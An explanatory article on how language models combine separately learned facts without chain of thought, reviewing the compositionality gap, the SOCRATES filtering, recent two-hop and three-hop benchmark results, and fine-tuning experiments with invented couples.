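# Latent Multi-Hop Composition: How Neural Networks Combine Facts They Learned Separately

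## What it means to combine stored facts without reasoning aloud

In latent multi-hop composition, a language model internally combines facts it learned separately, without writing out any intermediate step. A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. In doing so, it also learns many facts, most of which it can repeat when asked.

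Suppose one training document contains the sentence "Russ is married to Hay", and another, unrelated document contains "Hay was born in Showing". Someone then asks the model which city Russ's spouse was born in, and the model must answer immediately, without writing out its reasoning. Anyone who remembered both sentences would get this right. A language model may get it wrong, even if it correctly answers "Who is Russ married to?" and "Where was Hay born?" Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented Russ, Hay and several hundred other couples for *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, so that no model could have seen them before.

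Each of the two sentences states a one-hop fact, a single stored relation between two entities. The question about Russ's spouse is a two-hop question because answering it requires chaining both facts. Russ is the head entity, Hay, who links the two facts but is not named in the question, is the bridge entity, and Showing is the answer entity. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) uses "source" and "target" for what others call the head and answer entities.

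Researchers write this compactly by treating a relation as a function, which takes in one entity and returns another. Let r₁ stand for "spouse of" and r₂ for "birth city of". Then r₁(Russ) = Hay and r₂(Hay) = Showing, and putting the first inside the second gives the general form

r₂(r₁(e₁)) = e₃

in which e₁ is the head entity, e₃ is the answer entity, and the bridge entity is e₂ = r₁(e₁). The expression works from the inside out, so r₁ comes first although r₂ stands first on the page. Longer chains wrap further functions around the outside; the birthday of someone's friend's enemy takes three hops. The notation also assumes that each relation returns exactly one entity, which real life does not always grant, since people may have several children or several former spouses. Experimenters who build their own data can enforce the assumption, as Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop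 Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, did when they gave each of 100,000 fictional people one friend and one enemy.

### One pass through the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which produce each new token (a word or part of a word) in a single forward pass, one run of the input through the network from bottom to top. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. The model splits the input into tokens and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers in a fixed order. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately. The vector that leaves a layer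 is the vector that entered it plus the contributions of both parts. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. The number of layers does not grow with the difficulty of the question. Llama 3 8B, a mid-sized model from Meta, uses the same 32 layers for easy and hard questions.

What the model learned about Russ is stored in the numerical weights of its layers, not in a table. The model can use it only when the vectors pass through the layers that encode it, so each lookup uses up layers. Geva and colleagues traced this process for one-hop facts in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. Given the words "Beats Music is owned by", the early MLPs add many associations of the company to the vector at the end of its name. Information about the relation, ownership, moves to the last position in the text, where attention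 in the upper layers uses it to extract the matching association, "Apple". *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in the Qwen family, by contrast, factual associations lie more in the attention modules than in the MLPs.

With Russ, the model has to find Hay before it can look up Hay's birthplace, and it must do both in one pass through the layers. Balesni and colleagues describe this constraint in terms of where the facts are stored. If the marriage is stored in the tenth layer and the birthplace in the twentieth, the model can chain them. If the order is reversed, the pass is already beyond the tenth layer when the model identifies Hay, and a standard transformer can't go back. Facts scattered evenly over the layers would be in a workable order about half the time, or more often if the model stores some of them in several places. Layer order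 alone would therefore predict failure on many two-hop questions, but far from all.

Chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, avoids this problem. A model generates each token with one forward pass, then adds that token to the input for the next pass. Once the model has written "Russ is married to Hay", the next pass starts at the first layer with Hay's name in its input, and all the layers that might hold Hay's birthplace are still ahead. The model now only has to answer a one-hop question about Hay instead of the original two-hop question.

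In latent composition, a model combines facts inside the network without writing out any intermediate step. Many recent models reason at length in text that the user never sees, but this is still chain of thought, because the model reads the text back in. The LessWrong post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* therefore counted a response from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, whose reasoning mode users cannot switch off, as wrong if any reasoning came back with it. The tests did allow filler tokens, such as the numbers from 1 to 300 placed after the question. Filler gives the network more positions at which to compute, but it adds no layers and does not contain the bridge entity, so an answer given after it still counts as latent.

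### Deduction, induction and facts in the prompt

Composing two stored facts is a form of out-of-context reasoning. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, defines this as a model reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning without that reasoning appearing in the preceding text. His example is the question of who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. The bridge entity, which need not be a person, is the year 1989. Such a question calls for deduction, because the answer follows from two premises together, each stated explicitly in some document. Both premises are necessary, so a model could not deduce Showing without the sentence about Hay's birth.

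A model can also infer something that no training document states even in part. In one experiment in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), the researchers trained a model further on thousands of statements about distances between known cities and a place called only "City 50337". One statement puts City 50337 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. A single distance is compatible with a circle of places on the globe, but many distances together leave only Paris, and the trained model could identify the city. This is inductive out-of-context reasoning, the inference of a hidden value or pattern from many training examples. Formally, a hidden value z determines what the training documents look like, and a model can answer the test questions well only if it has worked out z.

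The deduction about Russ depends entirely on two documents, whereas the induction about City 50337 draws on many distances, and deleting almost any one of them would lose very little. A single question can also combine the two kinds of reasoning. The researchers asked their model what people commonly eat in City 50337. Answering requires inferring that the city is Paris and then recalling an ordinary stored fact about Paris, so induction supplies the bridge entity for a further hop.

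Both differ from reasoning over facts that the prompt supplies. *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) compares the two settings to open-book and closed-book exams. In the open-book setting, the model receives documents, usually including some irrelevant ones, and has to find and connect the right passages, whereas in the closed-book setting it has only its weights. If both sentences about Russ and Hay are in the prompt, the attention layers can read them directly, and the model need not retrieve either fact from its weights. Balesni and colleagues suggest that this is why models combine facts more easily when the facts are in the prompt. Karmim and colleagues also treat the settings as separate problems, on the ground that failures with stored facts do not extend to facts in the prompt. The prompt is not always the easier setting, so a result from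 either setting is poor evidence about the other. On the tasks in *Connecting the Dots*, GPT-3.5 did worse when it saw a sample of the examples in its prompt than when it had trained on them, although the researchers had chosen the tasks to highlight learning from training and had not tuned the prompts.

### Two measures

A model that has never learned where Hay was born will fail the question about Russ's spouse, whether or not it can combine facts. The usual measures therefore include only two-hop questions whose two facts the model knows, meaning that it answers correctly when asked for each fact by itself. Latent composability is the share of these questions that the model answers correctly without chain of thought, and the compositionality gap is the share it gets wrong.

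In a hypothetical test of 1,000 two-hop questions, an experimenter first asks the model the underlying one-hop questions separately, and it answers both correctly for 600 of the 1,000. She then asks those 600 two-hop questions without letting the model write out its reasoning, and it answers 240 correctly. Latent composability is therefore 240/600, or 40%, and the compositionality gap is the remaining 360/600, or 60%.

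Papers differ in the denominator they use for the gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) defines the gap as the proportion of all examples on which the model gets both hops right and the composition wrong. In the worked case, that is 360 of the 1,000 questions, or 36%. The paper also reports a relative gap, which counts only the examples with both hops right and corresponds to the 60% in the worked case. Plain accuracy is a third measure. If the model also answered 40 of the remaining 400 questions correctly, its accuracy would be 280/1,000, or 28%, and those 40 answers would need some explanation other than chaining two facts the model can state.

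The gap can rise even as a model improves. Suppose a later version can recall both facts for 800 of the questions and answers 300 of those correctly. It gets 60 more right than the earlier version, but its composability has fallen from 40% to 37.5%, perhaps because the newly learned facts are obscure and it recalls them less readily.

The model passes one-hop tests on both facts for all 600 questions, so these tests cannot separate the 240 where it can combine the facts from the 360 where it cannot. A tester may also underestimate the model, wrongly concluding that it cannot say where Russ's spouse was born because no training document states the answer.

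### Other routes to a right answer

A correct answer to a two-hop question is weak evidence of composition until the experimenter has ruled out easier ways to produce it. Biran and colleagues use the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. A model might complete it correctly because a web page in its training data stated that the performer of "Imagine" was married to Yoko Ono, in which case the model memorized the answer as a single fact instead of combining two.

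A model can also reach the right answer through a looser association. The song's title and Ono's name appear together in many texts, so a model may link the head entity directly to the answer entity, a shortcut that bypasses Lennon, the bridge entity. Or it may guess from frequency, naming the spouse of a performer whom people often write about. Guessing works best when there are few plausible answers. If a third of the characters in a data set were born in Showing, a model that always answered "Showing" would seem able to compose facts.

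Biran and colleagues screened for the last two by deleting parts of the prompt. If a model still answers Yoko Ono to "The spouse of the performer is", with no song named, it is probably guessing a popular entity. If it gives the same answer to "The spouse of Imagine is", which leaves out "the performer of", it is probably relying on the association between song and spouse. They dropped every question that a model got right in either shortened form. For Llama 3 8B, this removed about 10,450 of 82,020 questions, or roughly one in eight.

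Some questions that appear to require two hops need only one. The LessWrong post gives the example of asking for the day of the month on which the 17th US president was born. Writers so often introduce Andrew Johnson as the 17th president that the phrase is almost a second name for him, so the only hop left is from Johnson to his birth date. The post's data set avoids such phrases, and its templates allow enough different answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%.

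These precautions help, but they apply to questions and responses, and the problem may be in the training text. Karmim and colleagues object that the screening in *Hopping Too Late* does not establish whether the model saw the two facts together in training, and so whether it composed them or memorized them jointly. For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can check. Invented facts avoid the problem, since no text outside the experiment mentions Russ or Hay. The experimenter must still keep the marriage and the birthplace in separate documents, because a document containing both would let the model learn a direct link from Russ to Showing.

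## Tests of trained models on real-world facts

Press and colleagues named the compositionality gap in 2022. The measure suits real-world facts well because a trained model has already learned many of them, so the tester doesn't need to teach it any. But the model learned those facts from text the tester did not choose and often cannot inspect, so the tester can rarely rule out that it also learned the answer to the two-hop question. Balesni and colleagues considered the earlier evidence mixed and inconclusive, and used invented facts as a stricter control.

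Real facts are still worth testing, partly because engineers want to be able to correct the facts a model has learned. For example, a model might be asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. If the model always works this out from her birth year, correcting a wrong birth year inside the model also corrects the answer. If it has stored the answer as a separate fact, correcting the birth year won't change the answer.

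### Removing the shortcuts

The Johansson question also shows how hard it is to design a fair test. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But Johansson is American, and many documents mention her and the United States together. A model could give the right answer from that association alone, even if it had not learned when she was born.

Yang and colleagues (2024) built a data set called SOCRATES to get around this. For each candidate question, they searched about 4.8 billion documents for any that mentioned both the head entity and the answer entity. If they found one, they dropped the question, because that text could have taught the model to link the head entity directly to the answer. The search had to ignore the bridge entity, since a model can only learn Johansson's birth year from a document that mentions both her and 1984.

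They also checked against web search, which covers pages outside the collection, and removed questions whose answers a model might guess. That left 7,232 cases across 17 relation types.

Yang and colleagues then tested 41 language models, all from 2024 or earlier. The best models reached about 80% latent composability on questions with a country as the bridge, such as one asking for the national anthem of the country where a minor painter was born. Composability was only about 5 to 6% on questions with a year as the bridge, like the one about the Olympics. Models did far better when they could write out the intermediate step, so a model that failed to answer immediately could usually still connect the two facts.

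### What a single average hides

The bridge is a year in roughly 96% of SOCRATES cases and a country in a little over 2%. Adding up the counts for each relation type gives about 6,975 cases for years and about 166 for countries, which leaves some 90 for every other kind of bridge.

Suppose a model knows both facts in all of the country and year cases, and answers 80% of the country questions and 5% of the year questions correctly. It gets about 133 country questions and 349 year questions right, for a total of 482 out of 7,141, or just under 7%. A model that does equally well on years but fails every country question scores just under 5%. Both totals are low and close together, even though the first model can usually chain facts through a country and the second never can.

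The results make sense only when reported separately for each type of bridge. Even if each type had equal weight, the first model would score 42.5%, which is far below its score for countries and far above its score for years.

The 80% is also less certain than the 5% because there are fewer country cases. If the questions were independent, the margin of error from chance would be about six percentage points either way for the 166 country questions and half a point for the year questions. The true margins are wider, since a model does not know both facts in every case and questions that share a relation or a bridge are not independent. The 75-point gap is still larger than any plausible margin of error.

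The filter may have caused some of the imbalance. A text about a person often mentions things connected with their country, such as its capital or its language, and the filter removes a possible question for each mention. The text is much less likely to mention who hosted the Olympics in the year the person was born.

### How far to trust the filter

Yang and colleagues could not search the training data of many of their 41 models, so they searched 4.8 billion public documents instead. This is a reasonable substitute, because developers draw heavily on the public web, and two names that never appear together in billions of public documents probably don't appear together often elsewhere. But a model may also have been trained on licensed books, private collections or question-and-answer pairs written for training, and a search of public documents would miss any shortcut there. A search for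 names can also miss a document that uses a nickname or another language.

These gaps would make models look better at composition than they are. The filter can also err in the other direction by dropping a question because two names appear in the same document, even if the model never learned to connect them. Questions about famous people and places are the most likely to be dropped, since those names appear alongside so many others. The remaining questions therefore tend to be about more obscure entities, which a model may know less reliably even when it passes the one-hop test. For example, a model might combine facts about Johansson perfectly well, but its SOCRATES score wouldn't reflect that.

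Training a new model on known data removes the uncertainty about what the model saw in training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* because opaque pretraining data leaves room for memorization and accidental correlations. But such models are small and their facts are artificial. For a large commercial model, a SOCRATES-style filter may be the best an outsider can do.

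### Why countries and years differ

The difference between the results for countries and years is informative even if the filter is imperfect, because the same models answered both kinds of question without chain of thought and after the same screening. If a model succeeds on one kind and fails on the other, the cause can't be a general inability to parse nested questions or to do two lookups in one forward pass. The one-hop check also rules out missing knowledge of the individual facts.

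The models' success with countries may come from combining facts. Texts about a person indicate their country repeatedly, through places, institutions and often the person's name, whereas many give the birth year once or not at all. A model may therefore retrieve the country early in the forward pass, with plenty of layers left for the second lookup, but retrieve the year late or only weakly. A surname that sounds Finnish would help a model find the bridge entity, but the model would still have to get from Finland to the answer. Hidden shortcuts could also explain the success with countries, but this explanation is less simple because the shortcuts would have to be common for countries and almost absent for years.

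Yang and colleagues also found that internal representations of the bridge entity appeared more often on the types of question that models composed well, which fits this explanation. This correlation does not prove that a missing bridge causes the failures, since a model could form a representation of 1984 and then fail to use it.

A tester can learn little about how models handle one kind of fact from results for another. In 2024, someone who tested only country questions would have concluded that the best models could usually combine what they knew, while tests of only years would have suggested that they almost never could.

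### Does a larger model compose better?

Larger models know more facts, so they should answer more two-hop questions correctly even if they are no better at combining them. Yang and colleagues found that size had only a weak effect on latent composability, a measure that accounts for this difference in knowledge. This agrees with earlier measurements inside models on the TwoHopFact data set, where larger models were better at the first hop but not clearly better at the second.

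Models nevertheless develop this ability without being deliberately taught to combine facts. Yang and colleagues tracked it through pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text, and saw it emerge there.

How much pretraining this takes is hard to determine from finished models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models of known size on public text and gave them about the easiest possible two-hop problem. Each problem consisted of seven short sentences, which gave three birth years, three relations of the type "born in the same year as", and a question. To answer, a model had to follow one relation and then read off a birth year. Guessing would be right a third of the time. No model did reliably better than that, even with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable weights) and a trillion tokens of training text. The largest transformers reached about 50%,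 but most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text.

All the facts in that experiment were in the prompt, so it measured chaining without recall from the weights, and its results cannot be compared with the SOCRATES percentages. They do suggest that models learn the chaining step slowly from general text, and that a model of this size may have only just begun to learn it.

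### Models of 2025 and 2026

The models in SOCRATES are now old, and newer ones do considerably better. The main recent measurement on stored facts is Ryan Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (January 2026). He built questions by joining templates. Most begin with a fact that is a whole number, such as an element's atomic number or someone's age at death. That number then identifies a US state by the order in which it joined the Union, an element by its atomic number, or the winner of a Nobel Prize or an Oscar in a given year. Longer chains also ask for the state's motto or the winner's birthday.

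One example question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. The model must name the element immediately. Any other opening counts as an error, except for a few stock phrases such as "the answer is".

The table gives the share of questions that two of the strongest models answered correctly, with and without the numbers 1 to 300 as filler tokens.

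| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, released in 2023, managed 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three. Every model was at or near chance on four.

These accuracies are not adjusted for whether the models knew the separate facts, so they would understate composability if the models did not. Claude Opus 4.5, at least, knew nearly all of the facts, since it answered 99.7% of the one-hop questions correctly. It also answered 96.8% of the full questions correctly when it could reason first. Without reasoning, it failed more than two-thirds of the two-hop questions and did worse on them than Opus 4, which shows that a newer release does not always improve on an older one.

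The lack of a document filter is a more serious problem. Greenblatt tried to choose unrelated facts, but some of his templates are more open to shortcuts than others. One question asks for the motto of the 35th state to join the union. Any encyclopedia article on West Virginia is likely to contain both its place in the order and its motto, so SOCRATES would probably have excluded the question. Another asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year given by 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. People have had little reason to write about rubidium and that laureate together. A single score for both kinds of question does not show how much each contributes to it.

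Gemini's 60% is therefore not directly comparable with the 80% for countries or the 5% for years, and doesn't show whether models have got better or worse. Still, in many of Greenblatt's questions the bridge is a number that the model must find for itself, and in some it is a year. Gemini scored 46% without filler, so it must handle numerical bridges better than the models of 2024 handled years, unless shortcuts account for most of its correct answers. That seems unlikely given how arbitrary many of the questions are.

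The choice of facts affects the results here, as it did in SOCRATES. When Greenblatt kept only the templates he expected to be more familiar to models, Opus 4's score with filler rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 60% to 53%. He tentatively attributes the drop to Gemini being unusually good at recalling award winners, which the smaller set left out.

### Recalling two facts at once

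Greenblatt also tested questions that combine two independent facts, which a model can look up at the same time instead of one after the other. One came from the researcher Leo Gao, who predicted in 2023 that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without chain of thought. His test asked a model to add uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly in all 128 attempts.

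In Gao's harder question, the model must name the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The sum is now an intermediate result, which the model must use to look up the element. Gemini answered correctly 80% of the time with filler tokens and 20% without. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed every time.

A larger set of similar questions gave the same pattern. Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% when it only had to add two recalled numbers, but 7.3% when it had to name the element whose atomic number was their sum. Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.0% and 36.0% on the same tasks. These models can easily name an element when the question gives its atomic number, but they struggle to look something up using a number they must first compute internally, which uses some of their layers before the lookup.

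In a further test that supports this, Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt, so that it could match entries instead of recalling them. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than three-quarters of the four-hop ones. So it can follow a chain of links in one pass if it doesn't have to recall each link from its weights. It clearly does better here than the small models in *Physics of Language Models*, which could barely follow two links.

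### Measuring a model that prefers to think aloud

Current models usually reason before answering, and it is difficult to stop them. Greenblatt used prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's reply so that the model has to continue from there, and he relied on an outside service to report any reasoning by Gemini. He put the risk that unreported reasoning had greatly inflated Gemini's scores at a bit under 10%. Such inflation is less likely because he capped replies at 20 tokens, which leaves little room to reason, and because Gemini still scored at chance on four-hop questions, which reasoning would have made easy.

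Some developers do not allow prefilling. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) faced this problem when comparing 13 models on arithmetic with and without filler tokens. The paper warns that the results for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 may reflect selection effects. For instance, if a tester has to discard replies in which a model reasoned anyway, the remaining questions may be easier than average. The paper therefore presents its scores as evidence of how filler affects each model, not as a ranking. The benefit varied considerably between models, so a single filler setting can favour one over another.

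Other details of the prompt also affect scores. On Greenblatt's addition questions, with no worked examples in the prompt, Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 64.7% to 84.7% when he repeated the question five times. A low score may mean that the tester hasn't found a prompt that works, so these scores are better evidence of what a model can do than of what it can't.

### GPT-6 Astra

The largest recent improvement came in September 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani (2026) wrote 24 prompts and collected 540 answers each from Astra and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Subramani instructed the models to give the final answer immediately, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any reply. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

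Four of the prompts form a series of increasing length. The shortest starts with Belgrade and requires the model to identify the inventor the city's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The other three add more steps before these.

| Starting point | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Answers per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
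| The capital furthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |

The difference between 70% and 62% is four answers out of 50 and may be chance. The fall from 62% to 20% is harder to attribute to chance, and it is striking because Einstein's birthplace is well known. Astra seems to have been near the limit of how many steps it could handle. However, this was only one chain, and repeating a prompt 50 times improves the estimate for that prompt but does not show much about others. Subramani calls the exercise unsystematic, and he did not report testing each fact separately, so the figures are not composability scores. He roughly estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and that Sol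 can manage two or three.

It is unclear whether model size contributed to the improvement. Subramani suspects the architecture did. Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its internal state through the same layers more than once and so has more than one chance to retrieve a fact. He says OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model, not to looping. He finds that explanation unsatisfying because greater intelligence must still work through some mechanism.

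Astra also stands out on broader tests of what models can do without chain of thought. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks. It measured each model's time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time without writing out any reasoning. GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every year since 2019. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) puts Astra's at probably 15 to 40 minutes, though the estimate is rough because Astra scored close to 100% on many of the benchmarks. On one of them, a test of chained lookups, GPT-5.5 scored 63% and Astra scored 100%, even with ten links. The write-up does not specify whether the links were stored facts or entries in the prompt, a difference that matters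 a lot, as Opus 4.5's success with tables shows.

Without writing anything down, Astra can do mathematics that would take a person half an hour, but this time horizon does not carry over directly to combining stored facts. Subramani estimates that a person who knew the relevant facts would need less than two minutes to answer any of the factual questions Astra missed.

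## Experiments that teach models invented facts

Invented facts remove the uncertainty about what a model has already read. Suppose a model is trained on the facts that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay was born in Showing. If Russ and Hay appear only in the experimenter's training documents, and no document mentions both Russ and Showing, the model can say where Russ's spouse was born only by combining the two facts or by a lucky guess.

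Experimenters usually teach invented facts by fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a small set of new examples. This takes far less compute than pretraining a new model, and the finished model can already process questions about spouses and birthplaces. But it learns the test facts differently from nearly everything else it has learned, which may affect the results.

### Facts in separate documents

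Balesni and colleagues invented 693 triplets of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's birth city. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on these triplets.

For 450 of the triplets, the training data included both one-hop questions and the two-hop question, which was answered in one version with written reasoning and in another immediately. The researchers included these two-hop examples to teach the models the general method of going from a person to the spouse's birthplace. For the other 243 triplets, the models saw only the one-hop questions, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. Every question-answer pair came in 30 wordings, for a total of 54,000 training examples in the first group and 14,580 in the second.

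The rewording matters because a model can memorize a sentence without being able to use the fact in it. In an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, from 2023, models learned to reproduce biographies almost perfectly but failed nearly every question about people who were not in their question-and-answer training. They did better when the biographies restated the same facts in different ways.

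All four models that Balesni and colleagues tested recalled the separate facts almost perfectly. They also did well on the 243 unseen two-hop questions when they could reason in writing, although GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o-mini. When they had to answer immediately, all four did no better than chance.

Accuracy alone could hide partial success. Suppose a model raises the probability it gives the right city from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20 during training. It may still name the wrong city every time, but its loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, falls from 5.3 to 3.0. Balesni and colleagues therefore compared the loss on the correct answers with the loss on the same answers shuffled among the questions. For Llama and Qwen, the two models where they could measure this, the losses were nearly identical throughout training, so the models showed little or no preference for the right city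 over the answers to other questions.

Llama stayed at chance on immediate answers whether its training included all of the composed examples, only those with immediate answers, or none. It did learn from the examples with written reasoning, since leaving them out made it much worse at answering with written reasoning.

### Two attempted repairs

One possible cause of the failures was that fine-tuning stored the birthplaces in lower layers than the marriages. If it placed the facts at random, though, this would cause only some of the failures.

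Balesni and colleagues trained Llama in stages. They taught it the marriages by training only layers 0 to 12, then the birthplaces by training only layers 12 to 24, and finally the composed examples by training every layer. They ran this sequence twice. The loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

They also tried to make the model identify the spouse internally. For this they added a second term to the loss that training minimizes:

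L = L_LM + c · L_aux

Here L_LM is the ordinary loss on the text, and c sets the weight of the added term, L_aux. L_aux is high when the vector leaving the tenth layer at the end of the phrase describing the spouse does not represent the bridge entity. One version trained this vector to predict the spouse's name when passed directly to the model's output step, and the other trained it to resemble the model's input vector for that name.

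Neither version improved the immediate answers. L_aux fell to zero on the training questions but stayed close to chance on the test questions, so the model had probably memorized which spouse to represent in each training question instead of learning to look spouses up. The experiment therefore does not show whether a model that represented Hay at that point could then have found Showing. Balesni and colleagues also acknowledge that their extra term rewards a model for finding the bridge entity but not for using it.

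### Facts in the same document

The models did better when both facts about a couple appeared in one training document, with the marriage first. Llama could then answer some of the test questions immediately. It did about as well when a few details about the couple, such as their heights and their love of climbing, came between the two facts. Its accuracy fell when facts about three other couples came between them, and returned to chance with ten other couples, although its loss was still better than chance.

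Balesni and colleagues count this as successful composition, but their tentative explanation casts some doubt on that. When Russ and Showing appear in the same document, the model can learn that the first name predicts the second, without going through Hay. SOCRATES excludes real-world questions for this reason. The experiment is better evidence that a shared document helps a model answer than that the model chains two facts.

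Separate documents can also end up side by side in training, because developers usually pack several into each training sequence to avoid wasting computation on padding short ones to full length. *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, from December 2025, tests whether this affects how well models later combine facts from different documents. The researchers continued the pretraining of three open models on Wikipedia articles from two collections of multi-hop questions, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. They then trained the models to answer such questions from memory. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

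| Model | HotpotQA, one article per sequence | HotpotQA, two per sequence | 2WikiMultiHopQA, one per sequence | 2WikiMultiHopQA, two per sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 58.6 | 63.7 | 69.8 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.7 | 64.9 | 62.3 | 76.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3 | 72.3 | 66.5 | 77.8 |

Packing two articles into each sequence raised accuracy by 5 to 14 percentage points. Packing four to six generally worked a little better, but with ten, Gemma's score on HotpotQA fell to 57.7%, slightly below its score without packing.

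The gain depended on letting the model attend from one article to another. When the researchers blocked this, Gemma's advantage from packing two articles fell from 5.1 points to 2.5, and with a larger batch size it was 0.2. The combinations of articles also had to change between epochs, or passes through the data. When the same articles stayed together in every epoch, Gemma scored 57.0% and got the content of the articles wrong about twice as often as it did without packing. It may have come to rely on the neighbouring article as a cue.

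These results don't show that packing helps with questions like the one about Russ's spouse, because the models wrote out the articles they recalled before answering, which is a form of chain of thought. The paper uses "latent" to mean that the model answers from memory. Some of the improvement also came from better recall. With two articles per sequence, 70.7% of the titles that Gemma recalled for HotpotQA were relevant to the question, up from 65.6%.

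The packing was also unusually favourable, because the researchers drew each pack from the articles attached to a single question. If ten articles are split at random into five pairs each epoch, any given two will share a sequence about once every nine epochs. In ordinary pretraining, developers may draw documents at random from an enormous collection, so two related documents would very rarely share a sequence.

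### Facts in the prompt

Balesni and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B without fine-tuning. They put the relevant triplet and ten others in its prompt, in random order, and the model answered some two-hop questions without chain of thought. Choosing at random among the eleven cities would be right about 9% of the time, so 9% is a fairer baseline than zero.

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* that some models do little better than such a guess. Their prompts arranged invented names in simple chains, such as one that placed a species in a genus and the genus in a family. Llama 2 7B could follow a single chain. Adding one unrelated chain to the prompt halved the probability it assigned to the right answer across every topic. With more chains, it assigned about the same probability to the right ending as to each wrong one.

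To see how a model might get past guessing, Guo and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer on prompts containing five chains of abstract symbols. For about the first 400 training steps, the model learned to guess. A bridge entity appears twice in a chain, as the end of one link and the start of the next, whereas the final entity appears once. The model used this difference to rule out the bridges and then guessed among the five final entities.

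After about 800 steps, its accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%. It now worked through the chain one layer at a time:

1. In the first layer, each symbol that ends a link receives a copy of the symbol that starts it.
2. In the second layer, the final position, which holds the entity in the question, finds the symbol carrying a copy of that entity. This is the bridge entity, and the model copies it to the final position.
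3. In the third layer, the final position searches again, now for the symbol carrying a copy of the bridge entity, and so finds the answer.

Each further hop would take one more layer. Attention alone performs the hops, and the model's accuracy hardly changed when Guo and colleagues skipped its MLPs. But when models such as GPT-2 recall a stored fact, the early MLPs supply much of the information.

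Fine-tuning also had very different effects in the two settings. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on just 1,000 prompts, each with one relevant and one irrelevant chain, and it could then pick out the right chain from as many as five in its prompt. Balesni and colleagues gave their models 13,500 examples of immediate two-hop answers, counting all the wordings, and the models got no better at combining stored facts about new couples.

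### One invented fact and one real one

Balesni and colleagues had more success when they invented only the first fact. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that the favourite programming language of a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, was Scala. They then asked when her favourite language first came out, or who created it. To answer, the model had to combine the new fact about Nadia with what it had already learned about Scala.

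They made 17 data sets of this kind, each with about 20 invented facts, and tested 63 types of two-hop question. On average, the model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without chain of thought, clearly above chance. If all those correct answers involved real facts that it could also recall separately, its latent composability was about 20/65, or 31%. This figure is rough because it comes from averages over data sets with very different results.

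Nadia Virtanen's preference for Scala exists only in the experiment, so the model can't have read the answer to a question about her favourite language. However, a model can sometimes guess the bridge from a name. Another invented fact is that Nadia was born in Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname. The model would still have to get from Finland to the answer, and her surname doesn't help it guess Scala.

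The contrast with the fully invented facts is puzzling. In preliminary tests, Balesni and colleagues ruled out the learning rate, the number of epochs and the use of paraphrases as causes. They suggest that a model that has learned to produce Hay's name as an answer may not represent her in a form it can use for the next lookup. But models also learned Scala as the answer to a question about Nadia, and could sometimes use that answer to retrieve a second fact.

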